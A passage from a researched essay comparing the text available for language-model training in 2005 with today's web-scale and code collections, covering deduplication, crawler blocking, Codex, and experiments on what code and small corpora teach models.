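| HPLT 3.0, 2025 | 30 trillion | 13,000 |
| Qwen3's training text, 2025 | 36 trillion | 15,000 |
| DCLM-Pool, 2024 (almost unfiltered) | 240 trillion | 100,000 |

The first six rows add up to about 4.5 billion tokens. Bengio's network trained on 14 million words, less than half a per cent of that, and still needed three weeks, so computation, not text, was its limit. GPT-2 did not need much more text than was available in 2005. An essay from the Dwarkesh Podcast puts OpenWebText, an open collection similar to GPT-2's training text, at about 9 billion tokens, twice the 2005 total. The 2005 collections were much narrower, though, since half of the text was news reports and another third was old books.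 GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, nearly 70 times the 2005 total, which would have been out of reach then.

### How much text was on the web

In *The Indexable Web is More than 11.5 Billion Pages*, Gulli and Signorini (2005) estimated how many pages the major search engines would consider for indexing. To do this without copying the web, they sent 438,141 one-word queries in 75 languages to Google, Yahoo, MSN and Ask/Teoma, picked random pages from the results, and checked whether the other engines had those pages too.

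The overlaps give the relative sizes of the engines' indexes. MSN had 55.8 per cent of the pages sampled from Google, while Google had 78.4 per cent of those sampled from MSN. Both percentages describe the same shared pages, so Google's index must have been about 1.4 times as large as MSN's (78.4 / 55.8).

Gulli and Signorini estimated the size of the indexable web by assuming that the search engines had found their pages independently. On average, Google had 68.2 per cent of the pages in another engine's index, so they took it to cover 68.2 per cent of the indexable web. Google claimed just over 8 billion pages, and 8 billion divided by 0.682 is 11.7 billion, close to their final estimate of 11.5 billion from all four engines. The assumption is doubtful because every engine finds popular pages more easily than obscure ones. This makes the overlaps too large and the estimate too low, so 11.5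 billion is better read as a minimum, as the "more than" in the paper's title suggests.

*Web Structure in 2005*, by Hirate, Kato and Yamana, gave a second, much higher estimate of 53.7 billion pages in October 2005, including the many pages that websites generate on request. Generated pages can repeat the same material almost endlessly, such as a shop's catalogue sorted in different ways, so the higher figure doesn't necessarily mean five times as much text.

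Both estimates are in pages. Collections made from Common Crawl average roughly 650 tokens a page, so 11.5 billion pages would hold about 7.5 trillion tokens, and 53.7 billion pages about 35 trillion. Pages in 2005 may have been shorter, but even allowing for that and for other languages, the web probably held over a thousand times as much text as the published English collections.

A university could collect a good part of it. By October 2005, Hirate and colleagues at Waseda University in Tokyo had crawled 8.5 billion pages, more than Google claimed to index at the start of that year. By the same rough conversion, this is 5.5 trillion tokens, in many languages and with many duplicates. A team that made it a major project could therefore gather trillions of tokens in 2005. Today one organisation, Common Crawl, does the crawling for everyone. For *Dolma* (2024), an open collection of three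 trillion tokens, the developers downloaded the 24 most recent Common Crawl snapshots in eleven days in March 2023, leaving dozens of older ones unused.

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that Google's index had grown to about 250 billion pages with 510 trillion tokens of text, though the true amount could be several times higher or lower. That is 22 times as many pages as in Gulli and Signorini's estimate and nearly 70 times as many tokens. The increase in tokens is larger because Epoch assumes longer pages. Printed books would add much less text. Google counted about 130 million different books in 2010, which would contain 13 trillion tokens at 100,000 tokens each. That is still more than the lower estimate for the whole web of 2005.

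Epoch AI estimates that the usable stock of public human writing is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate is adjusted down for low-quality pages and up because a model can learn from the same text several times. Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, about an eighth of that stock, and Epoch expected the largest training runs to use it up between 2026 and 2032. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) judges that limited text already somewhat reduces the gains from larger pretraining runs.

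### Google's two trillion tokens

*Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (Brants et al., 2007) describes n-gram models that Google trained on up to two trillion tokens, nearly seven times the 300 billion used to train GPT-3 in 2020. The largest model stored counts for 300 billion word sequences, more counts than GPT-3 has parameters. It lacked the abilities of modern language models, which suggests that a large amount of training text is not enough to produce them.

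The model was one part of a translation system. In a patent application with the same title, Brants, Popat and colleagues (2008) explain how the parts fit together. To translate a French sentence f, the system looks for the English sentence e with the highest value of

P(e) × P(f | e)

The second factor comes from a translation model, which estimates how likely the French sentence would be as a translation of e. It learns from documents that exist in both languages, such as United Nations proceedings. The first factor comes from the language model, which is trained only on English text. When several candidates match the French about equally well, it gives the more natural English a higher probability.

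Smoothing the counts was difficult. The best method, Kneser-Ney smoothing, adjusts all the probabilities so that they still add up to one, and Google considered that this required too much computation for two trillion tokens. Brants and colleagues replaced it with a much cruder rule they called Stupid Backoff. If a five-word sequence occurs in the text, its score is the ordinary ratio of counts. If not, the model drops the first word, looks up the shorter sequence and multiplies the result by 0.4, repeating until it finds a match.

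Lecture slides from the University of Washington (2013) include web-scale counts that illustrate the rule. "Please close the" occurs 13,951 times and is followed by "door" 3,380 times, so "door" scores 0.24. "Please close the first" never occurs, although "Please close the first window on the left" is a good sentence. The model would next look for "close the first". If that were missing too, it would fall back on "the first", which makes up 0.86 per cent of the two-word sequences beginning with "the". Multiplying by the 0.4 penalty twice would give "first" a score of 0.0014. These scores don't add up to one, so they are not true probabilities and cannot yield a perplexity. A translation system doesn't need true probabilities, because it only has to compare candidates.

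Building the largest model took a day on about 1,500 machines. Jeff Dean, one of its developers, recalled on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025 that an early version of the translation system that used it took 12 hours to translate one sentence, because it made about 100,000 disk look-ups for every word. He compressed the counts and spread them over the memory of about 200 machines, which cut the time to about a tenth of a second.

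More text kept improving the translations, but the gains shrank. In the team's tests on Arabic news, each doubling of the text added roughly half a BLEU point or more while the models were small. Once the team was adding general web pages, each doubling added about 0.15 points, so 64 times as much web text would add only about one point. Stupid Backoff was clearly worse than Kneser-Ney smoothing with small amounts of text, but the gap narrowed as the amount grew.

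Other groups found gains of a similar size. *Reranking Machine Translation Hypotheses With Structured and Web-based Language Models* reports an improvement of up to 1.6 BLEU points from a method that used counts from up to a trillion words of web text to choose among finished translations. Two grammar-based language models also contributed, so the web text accounts for only part of the gain.

Google's model could use only the previous four words. It could not make a pronoun agree with a name two sentences earlier, or choose a word to suit the topic of the page. It also treated "door" and "gate" as unrelated entries, the weakness that Bengio's network was meant to fix. It could not follow instructions, because when it began to answer a ten-word instruction, it could use only the last four words.

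Duplicates explain little of the difference in size between Google's text and GPT-3's. In 2014, the developer of KenLM, a program for building n-gram models, used it in a similar project. The developer started with over 1.8 trillion tokens of English from Common Crawl and had 975 billion left after removing repeated sentences. If Google's text had shrunk by the same proportion, it would still have been three times as large as GPT-3's. By 2014, better software and hardware also made it possible to apply the full Kneser-Ney method to a collection of this size on a single machine.

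Longer sequences help only when they also occur in the training text. In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) built an n-gram model on five trillion tokens with no fixed limit on sequence length. It finds the longest ending of the prompt that occurs anywhere in the collection and predicts the next token from what followed it there. It picks the right token 47 per cent of the time, although it learns nothing about the meaning of words. When the last few words of a prompt are a new combination, the model has to rely on a short and uninformative match.

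Google's experience therefore shows that a large amount of text is not enough by itself. It is much weaker evidence about whether the text of 2007 would have been enough to train a transformer, because counting five-word sequences discards most of the information in a longer passage.

### From a crawl to training text

Common Crawl's program starts with a list of addresses, downloads each page and collects its links to visit later. Each snapshot contains a few billion pages, and the same page often appears in many snapshots. The raw files hold everything the website sent, including layout code, so a typical page takes up over 100 kilobytes but yields only a few kilobytes of text.

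The next step is to extract that text. Common Crawl supplies a plain-text version, but it keeps many menus, cookie notices and lists of links. The developers of FineWeb and DCLM-Pool instead used the raw pages and programs that try to identify the main text. *DataComp-LM* kept almost everything after this step, so its 240 trillion tokens are a useful starting point for measuring how much text later steps remove.

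FineWeb then removed pages on blocked sites, which were mostly pornographic, and pages that a small classifier did not recognise as English. Under half of the pages in Common Crawl are in English. It also used simple rules to remove pages with many repeated lines or hardly any normal sentences. About 36 trillion tokens remained, or 15 per cent of the size of DCLM-Pool. The share of the original text that remained was somewhat lower, because FineWeb drew on more crawls than DCLM-Pool did.

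Removing duplicates is difficult because two copies of an article may differ in their adverts or dates, and comparing every pair of pages would take far too long. Developers therefore use a method called MinHash, which gives each page a short fingerprint. A hash function turns every five-word sequence on the page into a number that looks random, and the method keeps only the smallest. The probability that two pages have the same smallest number equals the number of sequences they share divided by the number found on at least one of them.

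FineWeb's developers repeated this with 112 hash functions, in 14 groups of eight. They treated two pages as duplicates if all eight numbers matched in at least one group, which happens with probability

1 − (1 − s^8)^14

This is 77 per cent for pages with s = 0.75 and only 5 per cent for pages with s = 0.5. The method therefore catches most near-copies but leaves pages that merely quote the same passage.

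Removing duplicates within each snapshot cut FineWeb from 36 trillion tokens to about 20 trillion. Further quality rules brought it down to 15 trillion, about 6 per cent of the size of DCLM-Pool. Removing duplicates across all the snapshots would have left only about 4 trillion, but its developers found that this barely improved the models they trained. In the older snapshots, it removed good pages that reappeared in later years and kept worse ones, such as lists of keywords and badly formatted adverts.

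Because of this choice, the published totals overstate how much distinct text there is. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) estimated the number of unique tokens in several collections by removing near-duplicates across each whole collection. DCLM-Baseline, the filtered version of DCLM-Pool, shrank from 3.8 trillion tokens to 1.0 trillion. FineWeb-Edu, a version of FineWeb limited to educational pages, shrank from 1.3 trillion to 0.2 trillion. The Nemotron-CC collection has 4.4 trillion tokens without near-duplicates, plus 1.9 trillion that language models wrote, for instance by turning web pages into questions and answers. Those 4.4 trillion tokens are about 1,000 times the 2005 total, which is a fairer comparison of distinct text than FineWeb's ratio of 3,000.

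The strictest filters use a model to rate quality. To build FineWeb-Edu, the developers had a large language model grade several hundred thousand pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They trained a small classifier on those grades, used it to score the rest of FineWeb, and kept pages that scored at least 3. This removed 92 per cent of the tokens. The remaining 1.3 trillion tokens are about 0.5 per cent of DCLM-Pool, and the 0.2 trillion unique tokens among them are less than 0.1 per cent.

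These losses affect any comparison with 2005, because a newswire archive or the British National Corpus needed little of this cleaning, and a token of it may have been worth more than a token of raw web text. Strict filtering is partly a matter of taste, though. A page that fails a test of educational value may still teach a model something about how people argue or what they buy. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay suggests that large models can make use of such pages, and that filtering so strictly that a model must train on the remaining text many times can do more harm than good.

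### Restrictions on crawlers

Website owners have started to close off some of this supply, usually with robots.txt, a file that lists which crawlers may visit which pages of a site. Common Crawl obeys these files, but a crawler can ignore them. In 2024 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who audit training data, checked the websites behind C4, a widely used collection that Google had made from a 2019 crawl. In about a year, robots.txt files had put 5 per cent of C4's tokens completely off limits to AI crawlers. Among the most important and actively maintained sites, the share was 28 per cent. Terms of service, which a crawler cannot easily read, restricted 45 per cent of C4's tokens.

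Blocking became easier in 2025. Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, can refuse a crawler's requests instead of just asking it to stay away. In July 2025 it began to block AI crawlers by default on new customers' sites, after more than a million existing customers had chosen to block them. Its chief executive said in December that it had turned away 416 billion requests from AI crawlers since July. It is hard to estimate from that figure how much text the crawlers missed, because a crawler may request the same page many times. The Atlantic reported in November 2025 that the thousand most popular websites had come to block Common Crawl's crawler more often than any other, including OpenAI's.

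When a website starts blocking crawlers, the copies that Common Crawl made earlier aren't removed, so its archive of the 2010s remains largely open. Website owners can ask for their text to be deleted, and *DataComp-LM* matched each of its files to one of Common Crawl's so that its developers could make the same deletions. The restrictions affect newer text more than older text. They affect large companies less than researchers who depend on free copies, because the companies can buy text. OpenAI pays News Corp for access to its newspapers, and Anthropic bought millions of printed books and scanned them.

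## Public code and question-and-answer sites as training text

The standard text collections of 2005 held news, books and speeches but hardly any computer code, although programmers had already published a lot of it. SourceForge, a free hosting site that opened in 1999, had about 100,000 projects. Debian 3.1, a free operating system released in June 2005, included over 200 million lines of source code from thousands of programs. At ten tokens a line, that is more than two billion tokens, about as much text as English Gigaword.

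Programmers also answered one another's questions in public. In 2001 Google put online about 700 million messages from Usenet, a network of discussion groups that began in 1980. Most of the messages were not about programming. Open-source projects kept archives of their mailing lists, and volunteers wrote tutorials. These sources contained good answers, but a discussion could run to thirty messages, and the archives didn't mark which one had solved the problem.

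Debian's code alone was over a hundred times as long as the text Bengio's network trained on, so computation was the limit for code, as it was for prose.

### GitHub and Stack Overflow

GitHub and Stack Overflow both opened in 2008. GitHub stores software projects, called repositories, along with each set of changes that programmers save, called a commit. In its 2025 annual report, GitHub counted 630 million repositories, about 63 per cent of them public. In its 2026 report, it counted over 225 million developers and 34.3 billion commits in a year, according to @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* (2026). The yearly number of commits has more than tripled in two years.

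These counts are a poor guide to the amount of distinct code, because programmers often copy one another's repositories. Software Heritage, an archive that the French research institute Inria started in 2016, keeps one copy of each distinct file. It holds over 20 billion source files from more than 300 million projects. In 2024 the BigCode project, led by Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow, drew on this archive to build The Stack v2, a 67.5-terabyte collection for training language models that covers over 600 programming and markup languages. Removing near-duplicates cuts it to 32.1 terabytes, and the version filtered for training has about 900 billion tokens, some 400 times as many as Debian's code had in 2005.

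On Stack Overflow, programmers answer each other's questions. Its co-founder Joel Spolsky recalls in *Kinda a big announcement* (Joel on Software, 2021) that it became a standard tool within two months of its launch. It now has roughly 24 million questions and 36 million answers, according to PPC Land (2026). If posts average 200 tokens, they total 12 billion tokens, nearly three times as many as all the best-known English collections of 2005 combined but less than a thousandth as many as FineWeb.

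Few people still post new questions on Stack Overflow. PPC Land reports 1.34 million new questions in 2022, 789,000 in 2023, 399,000 in 2024 and 109,000 in 2025. According to KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026), there were 969 in September 2026, down from 109,120 in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. October's count had reached 808 by the 24th. Reports disagree about some months because the site's public database omits deleted questions, but the differences are tiny compared with the fall.

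Chatbots are probably the main cause of the recent collapse in the number of questions on Stack Overflow. The company's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that the share of surveyed developers who use AI tools rose from 44 per cent in 2023 to 79 per cent in 2025. But the number of questions a month had already fallen by almost half between its peak in March 2014 and the release of ChatGPT. Many users blame moderators who were quick to close questions and rude to beginners.

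At first the site seemed to be losing mainly its routine questions. Sharma and Li studied 9.3 million questions from 2018 to 2023, looking for topic tags that had never been used together before. Knowledge at Wharton reports that questions with such new combinations rose by 3.9 per cent after ChatGPT appeared, or roughly 1,672 a month. That increase can't have lasted, since by September 2026 the site received fewer than 1,672 questions a month in total.

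In response to reports of Stack Overflow's death, a vice-president of the company said that the knowledge has not disappeared and that people have changed how they get at it, according to Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026). The archive does survive, and the company licenses it to AI developers, but it has little on programming tools released after 2024. Models have to learn about those tools from manuals and code, and as KIberblick points out, nobody knows yet whether that will be enough.

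### What this text contains

A well-kept program describes the same thing in several forms. A comment describes in English what a function should do, the code does it, and a test gives an input and the expected output. The revision history attaches a short note, such as "fix crash on empty list", to the old and new versions of the changed lines. Ordinary prose seldom pairs a description with something a computer can check against it.

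On Stack Overflow, a question usually comes with the code that failed. Readers vote on the answers, and the person who asked can mark one as accepted. When Meta prepared text from Stack Overflow and its sister sites for its first Llama model in 2023, it sorted the answers to each question from highest to lowest score, so the best answer normally came right after the question.

Most of the kinds of text found on public code and question-and-answer sites already existed in 2005. SourceForge kept revision histories, and textbooks had long printed exercises with solutions. Votes on answers were largely new, and the later sites held much more text.

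Suppose someone on a question-and-answer site asks "How do I put name = 'ada' in capitals in Python?" and the best answer is "Use name.upper(), which returns 'ADA'." To turn this page into training text, the model developer's software removes the layout and joins the question and answer into one text. The model then predicts each token from the ones before it. The table shows three of these predictions, treating each word or piece of code as one token.

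| End of the text so far | Next token | What points to it |
|---|---|---|
| in Python? Use | name | The question uses this name |
| in Python? Use name. | upper | The Python command for capitals is called "upper" |
| Use name.upper(), which returns | 'ADA' | The question gives the original text as 'ada' |

If the model gives 'ADA' a probability of 0.5, the loss on that token is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. At a probability of 0.9, the loss would be about 0.11. The procedure is the same for a newspaper article, and nobody has to label anything. When someone types a similar question into the trained model, the text resembles the first half of a question-and-answer page, so the most likely continuation is an answer.

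Google's five-word model of 2007 could not have learned this from the same page, because 'ada' appears more than four words before 'ADA'. A correct prediction doesn't prove a model has learned what the command does, since the question already mentions capitals. Pages that show only code and its output are a harder test.

### How much of it developers use

Developers have raised the share of code over time. The Pile, an open collection from 2020, was about 8 per cent GitHub code and 5 per cent text from Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow. The training mix for Meta's first Llama was 4.5 per cent GitHub code and 2 per cent Stack Exchange text. *To Code, or Not to Code?* (Aryabumi, Su and colleagues, 2025) gives the share of code as 4.5 per cent for Llama 2 and 17 per cent for Llama 3.

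Code made up 17 per cent of the 15.6 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3.1 405B. That is about 2.7 trillion tokens, three times as much as the training version of The Stack v2, so Meta must have repeated code or collected it more widely. Models meant for programming use a much larger share of code. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-Coder on 70 per cent code, 20 per cent ordinary text and 10 per cent mathematics, and found that this mix beat ones with more code. The published shares are slightly too low, because ordinary web pages include tutorials and manuals containing code.

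### Codex

GPT-3 could write very simple programs although OpenAI had not set out to train it on code. To find out what a large amount of code would add, OpenAI collected Python files from 54 million public GitHub repositories in May 2020 and kept 159 gigabytes after filtering. It then trained GPT models on these files for 100 billion tokens and called the result Codex (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, 2021).

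Chen and colleagues wrote HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 small programming problems. Each problem gives the name of a Python function and a description of what it should do, and the model writes the rest. An answer counts only if it passes every test for that problem, with 7.7 tests per problem on average. They wrote the problems by hand because GitHub already had solutions to most existing ones, and a model might have memorised those solutions.

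| Model | Parameters | Problems solved at the first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 0% |
| GPT-J, trained on The Pile | 6 billion | 11.4% |
| Codex, small version | 300 million | 13.2% |
| Codex, largest version | 12 billion | 28.8% |

When the largest Codex model made 100 attempts at each problem, at least one attempt was correct for about 70 per cent of the problems. Further training on short, correct functions raised the share it solved on the first attempt to 37.7 per cent.

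The best models had passed 90 per cent on HumanEval by 2024, but these older results remain the clearest sign that a model's size cannot make up for missing text. The small Codex had less than a five-hundredth of GPT-3's parameters. By the usual rule, training the largest Codex on code took 6 × 1.2 × 10^10 × 10^11 = 7.2 × 10^21 FLOP, about 2 per cent of the computation for GPT-3, in addition to its earlier training on ordinary text. Researchers have since tried a more extreme case by giving a Python test to a model trained only on text from before 1931.

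### Whether code helps outside programming

Many developers believe that training on code also improves a model's general reasoning. The idea spread in 2022, when later versions of GPT-3 that had trained on code seemed to reason better than earlier ones. OpenAI had also changed other things, so the comparison could not show that code was the cause.

Early experiments did not separate the effect of code from the effect of more training text. In *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?*, Ma and colleagues found that code improved logical, legal and scientific reasoning. But the model with code was trained on about 42 billion tokens and the models without it on about 26.5 billion, so the model with code might have done better because it was trained on more text.

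Aryabumi and colleagues trained six transformers of 470 million parameters, each on 200 billion tokens, of which 0, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent were code and the rest ordinary text. They tested the models on 11 benchmarks of reasoning in English, two of factual knowledge and two of Python programming.

With 25 per cent code, the reasoning score was 3.4 per cent higher than with none, even though the model was trained on a quarter less prose. The score held up until code reached 75 per cent of the mix and then dropped, ending 18.3 per cent below the text-only model with code alone. The factual knowledge score fell from the start, by 3.4 per cent at a quarter code, 31 per cent at three quarters and 86 per cent with code alone. The programming score was zero without code and rose steadily with its share. These changes are relative, so a gain of 3.4 per cent would raise a score of 50 to 51.7.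 Only one model was trained for each share, so a gain that small could be partly luck, but the large losses could not.

Training on more code first and mostly text later produced larger gains. Aryabumi and colleagues trained a model on equal parts of code and text, then continued training it on 90 per cent text. It beat a text-only model by 8.2 per cent on reasoning and about 4 per cent on knowledge. Models with 2.8 billion parameters showed a broadly similar pattern. No model in the comparison went through two stages of text alone, so restarting the training may explain some of the gain. When another language model judged answers to 200 everyday prompts, models trained with code won by 6.6 percentage points, but with so few prompts a gap of that size could easily be chance.

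Aryabumi and colleagues ended some training runs with 40 billion tokens of selected high-quality text. Knowledge scores rose by 10.1 per cent when a fifth of this text was code, compared with 3.1 per cent when none of it was. This is hard to reconcile with the losses in the first experiment, and it suggests that adding some code late in training affects knowledge differently from including a large share throughout.

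When the total is fixed, every added token of code displaces a token of prose, so a loss could come from either the code or the missing prose. To separate the two, Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, trained 374-million-parameter transformers in two ways. One set read 132 billion tokens in total, of which up to 90 per cent was code. The other read 132 billion tokens of prose plus up to the same amount of code. The researchers trained each kind of model five times from different random starting points, and also trained models on prose alone to match the second set's larger totals.

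Code helped most when the answer had to follow a strict format. In one task, the model turned sentences such as "A hedgehog ate the cake on the bed" into a formula listing who did what to whom, and the test put familiar phrases in new positions. Raising the share of code in the training text from zero to half increased accuracy by about 7 or 8 percentage points in both sets. The models trained on code were no better at matching brackets, so they had apparently learned more about which word goes in which role. Multiplication and other arithmetic also improved, especially with long numbers, though the benefit peaked at 40 to 50 per cent code when the total amount of training text was fixed.

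The models trained with code were less accurate on tasks that depend on language or facts, including rewriting active sentences as passive ones, finding the shared root of several words, judging whether an indirect reply meant yes or no, and answering simple questions such as how many legs a horse has. These losses also appeared when the amount of prose was held fixed, so having less prose cannot be the only cause.

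Petty and colleagues then tested a wider range of non-programming tasks from BigBench, a collection of 204 tasks. On the multiple-choice tasks, with the total amount of training data fixed, code raised the best quarter of results and made results more uneven. The average change was not statistically significant, so their conclusion that code helps overall is stronger than this result supports.

With total tokens fixed, a moderate share of code helps a model with arithmetic and structured output, and perhaps a little with reasoning in English, but the model loses some factual and linguistic knowledge. The belief that code improves reasoning is therefore too broad. No model in these experiments had more than 2.8 billion parameters. Aryabumi's team expects the findings to hold for larger models, according to VentureBeat, but could not afford to check.

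More recent work looks at why code might help. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026) deals with small models that call other programs using a strict format full of braces, quotation marks and colons. Those symbols are common in code and rare in prose, so a model trained on 65 per cent code gives them a high probability from the start. Petty's models had no such advantage in matching brackets, possibly because they all received extra training on the required format before the test. *ObscuraCoder* (2025) scrambles the meaningful names in programs to make models rely less on the wording of code and more on what the code does.

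### Synthetic code and practice problems

Developers also train models on code that no person wrote. Aryabumi and colleagues had 3.2 billion tokens of synthetic Python solutions, generated from problem statements and formally verified. When they replaced a tenth of the GitHub code used to train a code-only model with this synthetic code, reasoning scores rose by 9 per cent and programming scores by 44.9 per cent. Training used 200 billion tokens in total, a tenth of which is 20 billion, so the model must have been trained on the synthetic code about six times over.

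Some of the gain in programming probably comes from the training text's resemblance to the benchmarks, which also consist of short Python problems. The gains were smaller, at 2 per cent and 35 per cent, in a model that later trained mainly on ordinary text. Aryabumi and colleagues also replaced 15 per cent of the GitHub code with equal parts of GitHub discussions, Stack Exchange pages and notebooks that mix code with explanations. This raised reasoning scores by 6.3 per cent and lowered programming scores by 9.4 per cent. It is unknown how much of either change was due to the questions and answers.

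Developers use practice problems mainly after pretraining. The model writes a program, a computer runs it against a set of tests, and training makes the model more likely to write programs like those that passed. The developer needs reliable tests but no correct program for the model to copy. DeepSeek used this method for programming problems when it trained R1, its reasoning model released in January 2025.

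The problems still come largely from human work. For *SWE-smith* (2025), Yang and colleagues created 50,000 repair tasks by adding bugs to 128 GitHub projects so that the projects' own tests failed. Forethought describes companies that have models rebuild whole pieces of existing software. It also notes that models often learn less from synthetic text than from human text, and that mixtures with some human text often do better than synthetic text alone. In published training mixes, developers have so far added synthetic code to scraped code rather than replacing it. The developers of the leading closed models do not disclose their mixes.

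The code available for scraping is also increasingly written by AI. GitHub received 1.4 billion commits in April 2026 and 7.4 billion in September, according to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code* (2026), and GitHub attributes the rise to AI agents. Agents started 17 per cent of pull requests (proposals to change a project's code) in March and over 40 per cent in September. According to @IT, projects accepted 90 per cent of the agents' September proposals within two weeks, compared with about 86 per cent of the others. Acceptance is some evidence that the code works, but it is weaker evidence than before if another agent reviewed the code.

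## Experiments on what models learn from small, large and old collections of text

Researchers can test what a modern network could have learned from the text available in 2005 by keeping the network's design the same and changing its training text. Such experiments suggest that 100 million words, the size of the British National Corpus, are enough to learn most of English grammar. Learning about the world takes far more text, and extra computation makes up for only part of a shortage.

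### Grammar and common sense

*When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues, 2020) tested 12 transformers trained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million or 1 billion words of Wikipedia and self-published books. It compared them with RoBERTa, a model of the same type trained on about 30 billion words. All these models learn by filling in words hidden in a passage instead of predicting the next word.

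BLiMP is a benchmark of 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one small detail. For example, "Nobody ate more than two cookies" is good English, and "Nobody ate at least two cookies" is odd. A model gets a pair right if it gives the good sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50 per cent. In one experiment, models trained on 100 million words came within 9 percentage points of human accuracy, and training on 300 times as much text raised accuracy by only 6 more points.

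Some rules took more text to learn than others. The models learned nearly all they ever would about agreement, such as "the dog barks" but "the dogs bark", from 10 million words. They needed up to 100 million words to learn questions like "What did you say she bought?", where "what" is the object of a verb much later in the sentence. Zhang and colleagues point out that agreement occurs in almost every sentence and usually involves nearby words. No model, including RoBERTa, learned the rule behind the cookie example.

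They also trained small classifiers to read grammatical information, such as a word's part of speech, from the numbers inside each model. The classifiers' scores had already made 90 per cent of the possible improvement with models trained on fewer than 20 million words. The exception was a test of pronouns that can only be resolved with common sense. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", a reader has to know that large objects don't fit into small ones. Scores on that test rose clearly only as the training text grew from 1 billion to 30 billion words.

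Zhang and colleagues also trained each model further on five tasks closer to practical use, taken from SuperGLUE, a benchmark of language understanding. The tasks included answering yes-or-no questions about a passage and choosing the more likely cause of an event. Here too, most scores improved fastest above 1 billion words, and almost none had clearly levelled off at 30 billion.

The published English collections of 2005 held about 4.5 billion tokens, or 3.4 billion words, which falls between the two largest sizes in this study, 1 billion and 30 billion words. A transformer trained on them would probably have known grammar about as well as RoBERTa did. Its common sense is harder to judge because the study included no models trained on amounts between those two sizes. RoBERTa's text also included news and web pages, so some of its advantage may come from variety rather than quantity.

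### A hundred million words

BabyLM is a yearly competition, first held in 2023, to train the best model on at most 100 million words. According to *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026), a child has encountered roughly this many words by the age of 13. The organisers supply a collection of speech to children, other conversations, children's stories, film subtitles and an encyclopedia in simple English. Entrants may use other text and any network design. Since 2025, they may train on at most 1 billion words, counting repeats, which allows ten passes over the full 100 million.

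*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some models in the 2025 round came close to a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on BLiMP, but all of them fell short of Llama and of people on a set of language-understanding tasks. The best entry in the main text-only track averaged 58.4 on the language tests, below the 63.0 of the organisers' best baseline model, a version of the previous year's winner.

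In results from 2026, models again did better on grammar than on knowledge. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) gives 80.75 per cent as the best English BLiMP score on the public leaderboard in early May. EWoK, another BabyLM test, measures everyday knowledge, and as on BLiMP, guessing scores 50 per cent. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports an EWoK score of 59.54 per cent, then the highest in the 100-million-word track. In *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026), four models trained on the same 100 million words scored between 74 and 78 per cent on BLiMP and between 52 and 55 per cent on EWoK.

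These models are also small, and the cap on repeats limits how much computation entrants can use, so too little text is only part of the reason for the low knowledge scores. Kim and colleagues, discussed below, removed the limit on computation.

BabyLM models also lack in-context learning, the ability to do a new task from instructions or examples in the prompt. The organisers wanted to test models this way because it would have taken less compute than training each one further on every task. They dropped the plan because the ability did not develop reliably with so little text. Charpentier and colleagues cite an earlier finding that the mechanism behind this ability appears only after a model has trained on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. The 2005 collections contain about that many, so a single pass over them might have been enough. Several passes would probably have helped, although the finding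 does not show whether repeated text counts as much as new text.

### How often a fact has to appear

Grammar recurs in every sentence, but a fact may appear on only a few pages of a large collection. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) compared models' accuracy on thousands of quiz questions with the number of training documents relevant to each question. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence, using software that recognises names of people, places and things.

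BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25 per cent of the questions correctly when 10 documents mentioned both names, and over 55 per cent when 10,000 did. On average, each tenfold increase in documents added about 10 percentage points, and each doubling added about 3.

This curve shows roughly how much accuracy a model would lose with a smaller collection. The English part of BLOOM's training text takes up 490 gigabytes, or perhaps 120 billion tokens at four bytes each, which is 27 times the 2005 total. If the 2005 collections covered the same facts in the same proportions, a fact that appears in 270 of BLOOM's documents would have appeared in 10. The model's accuracy on that fact would drop from about 39 per cent to 25.

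The assumption of equal proportions is crude, because so much of the 2005 text was newswire and old books, but it has some support. Kandpal and colleagues ranked the quiz questions by the number of relevant documents in each of five collections, and the rankings were very similar, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. Facts that are rare in Wikipedia tend to be rare in a web crawl too. However, all five collections are recent and came from the web.

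The document counts are imprecise. The researchers checked 300 documents by hand and found that only a third contained enough information to answer the question, so a count of 10 corresponds to about three useful documents.

Rare facts might also be harder for some other reason, so Kandpal and colleagues tested the cause directly. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, then trained another after deleting every document that matched a sample of the questions, about 30 per cent of the collection. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many matching documents, while the two models did about equally badly on questions with few. The second model also had less training overall, but by the curve above, 30 per cent less text should lower its score by only one or two points.

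Accuracy improves with model size as well as with more text. On questions with over 100,000 matching documents, the largest BLOOM model was more than four times as accurate as one with 560 million parameters, so a small model fails to store even facts that appear constantly in its training text. But Kandpal and colleagues, extrapolating from the BLOOM models, estimated that a model would need about a quadrillion parameters to answer questions about rare facts well. That is more than 5,000 times the size of the largest model they measured, so the figure mainly shows how slowly accuracy on such facts improves as models grow. Developers often avoid the problem by having a program find relevant documents and add them to the prompt, an approach that *RPDR* (2026) tries to improve for rare facts.

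### Making a small collection go further

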